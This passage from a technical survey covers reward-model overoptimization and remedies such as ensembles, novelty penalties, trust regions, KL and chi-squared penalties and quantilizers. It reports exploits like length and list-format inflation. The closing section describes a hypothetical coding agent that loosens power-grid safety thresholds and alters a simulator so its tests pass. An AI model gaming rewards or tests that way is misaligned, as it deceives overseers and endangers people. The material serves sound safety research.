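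The guarantee requires the error bound to hold for every design the search may consider. With normally distributed errors and κ = 2, the surrogate overestimates about 23 of every 1,000 designs by more than the bound, so a search over many designs needs a larger κ. But a very large κ makes the search useless. If the simulator has no random noise, σ is zero at designs engineers have already simulated, so as κ grows, the search eventually just picks the best of those.

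The lower bound also doesn't account for errors that σ leaves out. In the treatment example from the first section, unlimited data reduces the statistical uncertainty of the fitted line to zero, so the penalty is zero even where the line is badly wrong.

If a Gaussian process's assumptions are right, its prediction is already a shrunken estimate, and the design with the highest prediction has the highest expected value. Subtracting κσ then gives up some expected performance for protection against bad surprises. The penalty is more useful when nobody trusts the prior. In the shrinkage example, where the estimates were 2 and 3 with error variances of 0.25 and 4, κ = 1 gives lower bounds of 1.5 and 1. This reverses the order, as shrinkage did, but doesn't require a prior.

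### Designing from a fixed dataset

Pessimism matters most when engineers can't run the simulator again. In *offline model-based optimization*, they have only a fixed set of past designs with measured results, such as a few thousand proteins and their activity in a laboratory test. They fit a model to these records, use it to search for a better design, and commit to the result. When they can collect more data, they often favor designs the model is unsure about, because they learn more from testing them.

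The model in offline optimization is often a neural network, and the search follows its gradient, changing the design in small steps that raise the prediction. A Gaussian process's predictions usually return to its prior mean far from the data, but a neural network's may keep rising. Engineers can train several networks and subtract a multiple of their disagreement from the average prediction.

They can also train the network to make pessimistic predictions. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) adds a term to the training loss that lowers predictions at designs found by following the gradient and raises them at designs in the dataset. With this method they don't need to estimate σ, but they still have to choose the strength of the term.

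Researchers use the same idea in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy must learn from recorded experience. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trains a model of the environment on that data and subtracts a multiple of the model's estimated error from the reward at each step. Training a language model against a fixed reward model is a similar problem, because the preference data doesn't grow as the policy changes.

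### Three rules for an ensemble of reward models

An ordinary reward model returns one score and no σ, so developers often train several and compare their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores r₁, …, r_k of one response:

- the mean, μ
- the minimum, also called *worst-case optimization*
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, μ − λσ², also called *uncertainty-weighted optimization*

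Suppose five reward models score two responses. Response A gets 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, and response B gets 2, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.9. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is 4 for A and 0.02 for B.

| Rule | A | B | Chosen response | A's score if all five models give it 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.0 | A | 4.0 |
| Minimum | −1.0 | 1.8 | B | 4.0 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.0 | 1.99 | B | 4.0 |

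The variance rule picks B only if λ is above about 0.25. Choosing B avoids a bad response if the four high scores are wrong, but if the −1 is wrong, it means giving up a response worth 4 for one worth 2.

The last column shows the case where no rule helps. If A is a bad response and all five models wrongly give it 4, the variance is zero, the minimum equals the mean, and every rule picks A.

The right multiplier λ also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances, so a λ that works for one set of reward models may be far too strong or too weak for another. A penalty on the standard deviation, as in the lower confidence bound, avoids this problem because the standard deviation only doubles.

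### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single worst-case problem. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p. An imaginary opponent may replace p with any distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

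r̃ = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q, p)}.

To solve this, let C be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution proportional to p·e^(−r/β), which shifts probability toward low rewards. Since ln(Q*/p) = −r/β − ln C, the quantity in braces equals

β·KL(Q, Q*) − β ln C.

The first term is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so

r̃ = −β ln E_p[e^(−r/β)].

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/2β²), and the effective reward is

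r̃ = μ − σ²/2β.

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The other two rules are limits of the general formula when p gives each model's score equal probability. As β grows, the penalty for changing p keeps the opponent's probabilities close to p, and r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent can put all the probability on the lowest score, and r̃ approaches the minimum.

| β | A, general formula | A, normal formula | B, general formula |
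|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −17.00 | 1.92 |
| Close to 0 | −1.00 | Falls without limit | 1.80 |

A's scores are far from normally distributed, so the two formulas disagree at small β. At β = 0.1, the formula that assumes a normal distribution gives −17, although no model scored A below −1.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the penalty on the opponent and for the KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference policy, which sets λ to 1/(2β) and leaves nothing to tune. They do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two values need not be equal. In practice the two can differ greatly. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 with a KL weight of 0.01 in reinforcement learning, where the formula would give λ = 50. At that value, a standard deviation of only 0.2 would lower a response's score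 by 2 points. Hahami and colleagues report no training runs, so nobody has shown that 1/(2β) is a good default.

Uncertainty alone doesn't imply a penalty either. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, in which the chance that a response counts as optimal is proportional to e^(r/β). Averaging over the uncertain reward gives a score of μ + σ²/(2β), which is higher for more uncertain responses. The penalty's minus sign comes from choosing to guard against an opponent, which is reasonable here because policy optimization favors overrated responses, much as an opponent would.

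### Estimating variance from five models

Five models give a poor estimate of the variance. If k scores come from a normal distribution with variance σ², and s² is the usual estimate with k − 1 in the denominator, then (k − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with mean k − 1 and variance 2(k − 1). The relative standard error of s² is therefore √(2/(k − 1)), which is 71 percent for five models, 32 percent for 20, and 10 percent for about 200.

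Selection makes this worse. With five models, s² is below a tenth of the true variance for 1.75 percent of responses. These responses are barely penalized, so a search over many candidates favors them. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to the uncertainty estimate.

The general formula is no easier to estimate. With few models, the estimate of the effective reward is too high on average, and a single low score dominates it when β is small. Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles.

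### Experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a gold-reward experiment like that of Gao and colleagues. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

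For best-of-n, they used 44-million-parameter proxies and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4. All three rules beat the average single proxy, with final gold scores up to about 30 percent higher with clean labels and 75 percent higher with flipped labels. With flipped labels, the gold score eventually declined under the mean rule but not under the two cautious ones.

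Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy, preventing overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which clearly lowered the final gold score.

With flipped labels, the variance among the five proxies grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20 percent when it was trained with the variance penalty. The penalty kept the policy where the proxies agreed. Some overoptimization remained without a KL penalty, probably because the policy was exploiting errors that the proxies shared.

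This experiment is an easier test for ensembles than real ratings would be, because random label flips don't favor any kind of response and so give the proxies no consistent bias to learn. Real raters may all prefer long or confident answers, and training with another random seed does not remove that preference.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and examined the policies' outputs. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch that differed only in random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

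The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they differed much more when the researchers used them to select responses. When two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they ranked different ones first more than half the time, in both summarization and helpful dialogue.

Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-n on summaries of Reddit posts, with the largest proxies and the mean rule, the summaries these ensembles selected beat the starting policy's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles that shared pretraining and 85.3 percent for single models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the proxies' errors. A different language model also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more overoptimization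 in reinforcement learning.

The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of members. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The mean was usually best or close to best, and the minimum was generally worse than the others. The median is statistically robust, but it isn't cautious. In the example with five models, A's median is 4, so it picks A.

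Even ensembles with separate pretraining allowed several kinds of exploitation:

- In helpful dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled.
- In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to get wrong.

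Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so disagreement between the models did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

No statistic computed from the scores can detect an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Model j scores a response at q + e_j, where q is the response's true quality and e_j is the model's error. If q were higher by any amount h and every e_j were lower by h, the shared error would be different, but all the scores, and therefore their disagreement, would be the same. Developers need information from outside the ensemble, such as an exact check of the answer, to detect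 the shared error.

Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much a correlated ensemble is worth. If J models have errors with equal variance and average correlation ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. In their measurements, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. With equal variances, this implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned model, whose own errors look like errors common to the rest.

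They then compared several rules on grade-school mathematics, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers from a very small language model. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 44 of the 120 test problems. Choosing by the mean score found a correct answer on 12 problems, choosing by the lowest score or with an uncertainty penalty found one on 13 each, and using the best single model found one on 9. The one-problem difference between the mean and the two more cautious rules is no evidence that caution helps, and every rule failed on most of the problems that had a correct answer to choose.

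Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that if an ensemble's members are independent draws from the same training process, then as the ensemble grows, a policy trained on their mean approaches one trained on the process's average reward model. The ensemble's errors disappear in this limit if that average equals the true reward, but otherwise the bias remains at any ensemble size.

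A weak KL penalty can make such a bias very harmful. The best policy for a proxy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the best policy for the true reward, multiplied by e^(error/β), where β is the penalty's weight. If the proxy overestimates a response's reward by 1 point, this factor is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

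Developers can also estimate uncertainty by how unfamiliar a response is, rather than by whether several models agree about it. *From Curiosity to Caution* adapts a reinforcement learning technique in which researchers train a network to predict features of an agent's surroundings and reward the agent for visiting places where the network predicts poorly. The paper turns this reward into a penalty, so unfamiliar responses lose points.

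The method, called *caution*, has three steps.

1. Have the policy write ordinary responses to a set of prompts, and record the reward model's internal activations at one layer.
2. Train a small network to predict these activations from the prompt and response.
3. When choosing among new responses, subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward model's score.

The network's prediction error is low on text like its training examples and high on unusual text, so the error measures how unusual a text is. The researchers trained the network on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They then chose among n answers, with n up to 512, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K and two harder test sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

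| Test set | | Reward model | Novelty penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Best n | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| | n = 512 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | Best n | 11.5 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| | n = 512 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | Best n | 17.3 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| | n = 512 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the other two test sets, choosing responses by the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward model's score, clearly on BigBench-Hard and narrowly on MATH-500. On these problems, the score seems to have been misleading among the responses that mattered, and a penalty can only partly offset a misleading score. A developer who saw this result would do better to replace the reward model than to tune the penalty.

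The results may also depend on the format of the answers. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, although the answer lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On a different problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer with the required line from 976th to first. Preferring typical responses thus also means preferring the expected format, and the paper doesn't separate this benefit from better detection of wrong reasoning.

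In a further test on GSM8K, the predictor had to predict the output of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's activations. Accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent when it predicted the activations. In another test, larger predictors matched the activations more closely but gave slightly worse selections, probably because they also predicted well for unusual text.

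The paper proves that caution outperforms ordinary best-of-n in a simplified linear setting. The proof assumes that the reward model errs only on unfamiliar features. A reward model biased toward confident-sounding answers violates this assumption, because such answers are common in ordinary text. A novelty penalty can also reject a correct answer just because it is unusual, for example when a proof uses a method that is rare in the policy's outputs.

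Novelty detectors and ensembles miss different errors. If five reward models all overrate a strange response, a novelty detector may still lower the response's score. If the models disagree about an ordinary response, their disagreement shows uncertainty that the detector misses.

### What the methods cost

The cheapest methods reuse the language model inside the reward model. This model turns a prompt and response into a list of d numbers, z, and a final layer turns z into a score. A Bayesian last layer estimates the score's standard deviation as

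u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z),

where H is the sum of (z₊ − z₋)(z₊ − z₋)ᵀ over the training comparisons, plus a multiple of the identity matrix. Here z₊ and z₋ belong to the preferred and rejected responses. If the training pairs differed often and widely in some direction, H is large in that direction and u is small. With d = 4,096, computing u takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than one pass through a language model with billions of parameters.

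The table compares the extra costs relative to a single reward model, for ensembles of five.

| Method | Extra training | Extra work for each response |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | Four more pretrained and fine-tuned models | Four more full scorings |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | Four more fine-tuned models | Four more full scorings |
| Ensemble of small networks on one frozen model | Four more small networks | Very little |
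| Bayesian last layer | One matrix, computed from the existing comparisons | One matrix multiplication |
| Novelty detector | One small network, trained on unlabeled responses | About as much as one more scoring |

Separate pretraining is too expensive for most developers, although Eisenstein and colleagues found that it gave the most useful ensembles in their experiments. *RewardUQ* stopped at 4 billion parameters because even ensembles of retrained adapters required so much computation. The ensembles that need less computation and the Bayesian last layer all rely on one set of features, so they cannot distinguish an exploit from a good response with the same z.

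In reinforcement learning, the policy trains against the penalized score, so it may learn to write overrated responses that get a low uncertainty penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* tested only best-of-n, where the policy stays fixed and cannot adapt to the penalty.

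## Limiting how far the optimizer may move

A penalty on uncertain predictions is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate. Another safeguard needs no such estimate. Engineers let the optimizer move only a short distance from a design they have already checked, run the accurate model on the new design, and use the result to decide how far the optimizer may move next. The area it may search at each step is called the *trust region*.

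### Trust regions in engineering

*A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, 1998) describes the procedure for a fast model *a* and an accurate model *f*, where lower values are better. Each round starts from the current design *x*.

1. Adjust the cheap model so that its value and slope at x match those of the accurate model.
2. Search the cheap model for the best step s that is no longer than the radius of the trust region.
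3. Run the accurate model at x + s.
4. Divide the actual improvement by the predicted one: r = [f(x) − f(x + s)] / [f(x) − a(x + s)].
5. Move to the new design if f has fallen, and otherwise stay at x. Shrink the region if r is below about 0.10, enlarge it if r is above about 0.75, and otherwise leave it alone.

Suppose an engineer wants to reduce a wing's drag, now 100, by changing its sweep angle. The fast model of drag is a straight line with the correct value and slope at the current angle, and the radius that limits each change in angle doubles or halves.

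| Round | Current angle | Radius | New angle | Predicted drag | Actual drag | r | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 4° | 24° | 90 | 92 | 0.80 | Accept, double the radius |
| 2 | 24° | 8° | 32° | 80 | 95 | −0.25 | Reject, halve the radius |
| 3 | 24° | 4° | 28° | 86 | 88 | 0.67 | Accept, keep the radius |

In round 2, the fast model predicts that drag will fall by 12, but the accurate model calculates that it rises by 3. The engineer keeps the 24° wing and has wasted only one run of the accurate model.

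Shrinking the region works because the two models agree at the current design. In round 1, a step of s degrees has a predicted improvement of 2.5s and an error of 0.125s², so the ratio r is 1 − 0.05s, which approaches 1 as the step gets shorter. If the approximate model had the sign of the slope wrong, even the shortest step would increase drag.

Engineers can multiply a crude simulator's output by a correction factor to make it agree with an accurate simulator. If the crude simulator gives 80 for a design and the accurate one gives 100, the factor at that design is 1.25. The factor varies linearly with the design so that the slopes also match there.

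Alexandrov and colleagues show that, with this agreement, the procedure has the same convergence guarantee as classical trust-region methods. From any starting design, the slope of f comes arbitrarily close to zero. The guarantee requires that f is smooth and has a lower limit, that the curvature of the approximate models stays bounded, and that each step achieves a fixed fraction of the improvement available from simply moving downhill. A point with zero slope is usually a local optimum, so a better design may exist elsewhere.

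Alexandrov's *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO* extends the framework to general nonlinear problems and to designs that involve several engineering disciplines. When the accurate model doesn't provide derivatives, engineers can use the approach in *A surrogate management framework using rigorous trust-regions steps* (2011), which adds surrogates to a derivative-free method without losing convergence.

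Engineers also use *move limits*, which restrict the step in the same way, but they set and change these limits by intuition. Alexandrov and colleagues knew of no convergence proof for algorithms that use move limits.

### KL limits as move limits

The KL penalty used in training against a reward model is closer to a move limit than to a trust region. Aouad and colleagues describe a divergence budget fixed in advance as the consensus recipe against overoptimization. Some training software adjusts the penalty's weight during a run, but only to hold the KL divergence near a target the developer chose beforehand. The penalty also keeps pulling the policy back toward the same reference policy, whereas a trust region is re-centered on each accepted design, so an engineer can move any distance from the starting design in checked steps.

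Reinforcement learning algorithms often have their own trust region, which limits how far each update moves the policy from its latest version. This limit keeps the algorithm's estimates of the reward model's score reliable, but it does not protect against errors in the reward model.

A developer could resize a KL limit the way engineers resize a trust region. They would train to a small KL divergence, have people compare the new policy's responses with the old policy's, and divide the actual gain in win rate by the gain the reward model predicted. For the chat model updates reported in *CharacterFlywheel*, this ratio never exceeded 0.69, so the engineers' rule would not have enlarged the region after any of them.

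Each check requires many comparisons. With 2,500 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is 1 percentage point. If the predicted gain is 5 points, the standard error of the ratio r is 0.2, which is enough to distinguish 0.75 from 0.10 but not values much closer together.

Resizing the limit would also not provide the convergence guarantee, because a reward model may have the wrong slope at the current policy. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on legal questions was already falling at the first recorded training steps. A smaller region would only have slowed the decline, and the developer would have had to correct the reward model with new data. The closest existing method is probably the search by Moskovitz and colleagues, which measures the true objective during a run and adjusts its reward targets accordingly.

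Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves it out because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Mistral gave a similar reason in *Magistral* (2025), and added that running a copy of the reference policy wasn't worth the computation. DeepSeek kept a small penalty when it trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025, but periodically replaced the reference policy with the latest policy. This moves the center of the region without testing whether the last move was an improvement. These runs relied heavily on exact checks of answers in mathematics and programming, which leave fewer errors for a KL penalty to guard against, so their success is only weak evidence that training against a learned reward model can do without the penalty.

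### Early stopping and tuned best-of-n

Developers can also limit how far the policy moves by ending training early. They save the policy at intervals, measure the true objective for each saved version, and keep the best one. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty in their experiments affected the gold score much as early stopping did. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. Because early stopping uses the true objective, it is closer to a trust-region method than a preset KL limit is. But after rejecting a step, a trust-region method tries a shorter one, whereas early stopping ends the search.

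For best-of-n, the corresponding choice is n. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tune it with a sample of responses whose true values they know. With Q(u) again standing for the average true value at proxy rank u, the derivative of the expected true value with respect to n is the average of

Q(u)·(1/n + ln u)

over the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the best n is where this average crosses from positive to negative. For the fitted line in the first section, which was wrong only in the top hundredth of its range, the best n is 14. The average true value there is 0.875, compared with 0.63 at n = 100. To find that n, a developer would need true values for responses in the top hundredth, which a small random sample might not contain.

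### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit can fail even if the policy stays extremely close to the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for *heavy-tailed* rewards, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. A policy that occasionally produces an extremely high-scoring response can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays close to zero.

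Suppose the policy gives scores above a threshold t a total probability of 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This adds roughly 10 points or more to the average score at every t. If q is the reference policy's probability of a score above t, and p = 10/t, the KL divergence is approximately

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The table compares a heavy tail, q = 1/t³, with an exponential one, q = e^(−t). The last column gives the heavy tail's *chi-squared divergence*, another measure of distance between policies that is relevant below.

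| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100,000,000 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme. If true values have light tails, a policy this close to the reference policy has nearly the same average true value, so all of the gain in score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the policy is not necessarily worse than the reference policy.

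The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which may leave room for true improvement. They are more worried about a hard cap on the KL divergence. Once a policy reaches the cap, it can raise its average score further by making its exploits more extreme, and it can stay within the cap by giving up some quality in ordinary responses.

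Capping each response's score removes the heavy tail, but it causes a problem when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, receives the same penalty for an enormous loss as for a large one.

If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, the best policy's average true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that true values have no upper limit.

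### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama responses. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because of one outlier.

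Random samples give little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model, whose probability of writing that sequence was about e^(−1,340). A policy that used it 1 percent of the time would gain only about 0.02 points for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, whereas the theorem requires a large gain for a small divergence. But the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2,000 possible sequences, and both reward models are old and small by current standards.

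The finding is puzzling because light-tailed, independent errors should not cause the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value. In their example, true values are standard normal and the proxy is right on average at every true value. Its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre responses, those with true values between −1 and 1, and are zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses, because a mediocre response can score 8 with an error of about 3.5 standard deviations, while any other response needs a true value 8 standard deviations above average. However high the threshold, the selected responses have an average true value of at most about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because responses near the top of the mediocre range need slightly smaller errors.)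 Light tails alone therefore do not make a reward model safe to optimize.

### Chi-squared penalties

Chi-squared divergence is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. If a policy makes a response a million times more likely, that response counts as a million in the chi-squared average but only as 14 in the KL average. The penalty on the exploit in the table therefore grows as the exploit becomes more extreme.

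The chi-squared divergence also limits the damage from reward errors directly. Let e be the error of a response's score, and w = π/π_ref. The change in the average error from the reference policy to the new one is the reference policy's average of (w − 1)(e − ē), where ē is its average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√(χ²) × σ_e,

where σ_e is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. A developer can estimate σ_e from ordinary responses with known true values. The errors may depend on the true value and may even have heavy tails, as long as σ_e is finite.

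Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about the true objective. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)] / ρ.

For best-of-n on a single prompt with normally distributed proxy scores, the chi-squared divergence is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, and the proxy gain is the expected maximum of n normal draws. With ρ = 0.8, the formula guarantees an improvement up to about n = 20, and the guaranteed gain at n = 10 is 0.37 standard deviations. With ρ = 0.5, the guarantee holds only up to n = 5. These limits are conservative. If proxy and true reward were jointly normal, more selection would always increase the expected true reward.

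*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the penalty to direct preference optimization. The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of the algorithm, replacing ln(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty's weight is β, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by at most a factor on the order of 1 + 1/β, compared with e^(1/β) under a KL penalty. At β = 0.1, 1 + 1/β is 11 and e^(1/β) is about 22,000.

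Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The reference policy gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives an excellent response, worth 1, and a bad one, worth 0, so rarely that neither appears in the preference data, and the reward model happens to confuse them. The rest of the time, the policy gives a fourth response, also worth 0. The table shows the best policies under this reward model if the two rare responses each have a probability of 0.5 percent.

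| β | KL: decent response | KL: bad response | KL: true value | χPO: decent response | χPO: bad response | χPO: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.42 | 78% | 2% | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.00 | 95% | 5% | 0.47 |

The KL penalty does slightly better at β = 0.2, but if β is too small, the optimized policy gives the bad response almost every time. The reference policy averages 0.255.

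In the general proof, the amount of data χPO needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, as it does for the method of Barla and colleagues. The proof assumes that a single reward function explains all preferences. Huang and colleagues show that no algorithm can have such a guarantee without this assumption.

Their experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, which summarized Reddit posts, showed the same pattern. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

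| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual settings in the first row, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates bad settings, though it still did worse after four passes at β = 0.05.

Laidlaw and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning against a reward model. The reference policy had a gold score of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a comparison run trained against the gold model because enough optimization could exploit that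 model too.

In their other tests, what the penalty measured mattered more than its formula. One policy set insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, and its proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A penalty on changes in the dose did not improve on the reference policy, because slightly smaller doses at every step add up to dangerous glucose levels. A penalty on changes in how often the policy reached each combination of patient state and dose cut the shortfall in true reward by about a third. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, but they differ for AI agents that act over many steps, where small changes in behavior can lead to very different situations.

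Like a novelty penalty, all of these penalties can discourage responses that are unusual because they are good. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes limits on the whole distribution for this reason.

### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* ranks the reference policy's responses by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best. Jessica Taylor proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016). Since the top fraction gets all the probability, no response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. If the reference policy writes a dangerous response one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000. This limit holds however wrong the proxy is, but it is useful only if the reference policy is already very safe.

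Best-of-n similarly never makes a response more than n times as likely. It favors the very top responses, while the quantilizer chooses evenly among the top fraction q. In the fitted-line example, a random choice from the top tenth has an average true value of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for best-of-10. A random choice from the top hundredth averages only 0.50, because that whole range is flawed. The developer still has to choose q, which is difficult for the same reason as choosing n.

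Kwa and colleagues analyze a method similar to quantilization that picks at random from all responses scoring above a threshold. If the errors in the score are independent of the true value and have much heavier tails, the gain in true value disappears as the threshold rises, as it does for best-of-n at large n. A quantilizer with a very small q would have the same problem.

### Strong optimization of the wrong goal

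Many of these limits give up some performance to avoid a loss, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the loss could be. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a proxy that scores outcomes rather than actions. In one example, a coding agent manages a power grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

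In their model, almost all possible outcomes are far worse than the present state of the world. Random behavior is harmless because it rarely changes much, and the danger comes from competence. They prove that a proxy can be safe for such an agent only if it contains at least

D/p

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one that succeeds with a probability equal to the lowest acceptable value and one that succeeds with roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If these are 0.5 and one in a million, D is about 9 bits. If p is also one in a million, the proxy needs at least 9 million bits. A preference label carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 9 million comparisons, and Marklund and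 colleagues expect the real figure to be astronomically larger.

The bound assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another, an assumption similar to the independence assumption of Aouad and colleagues. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that this is unlikely to help much. But p then refers to a whole group, so if a capable agent can always reach some recognizable group, such as outcomes where the grid keeps its present safety thresholds, p is 1 and the bound falls to 9 bits. The theorem is therefore much more worrying for goals whose acceptable outcomes have little in common.

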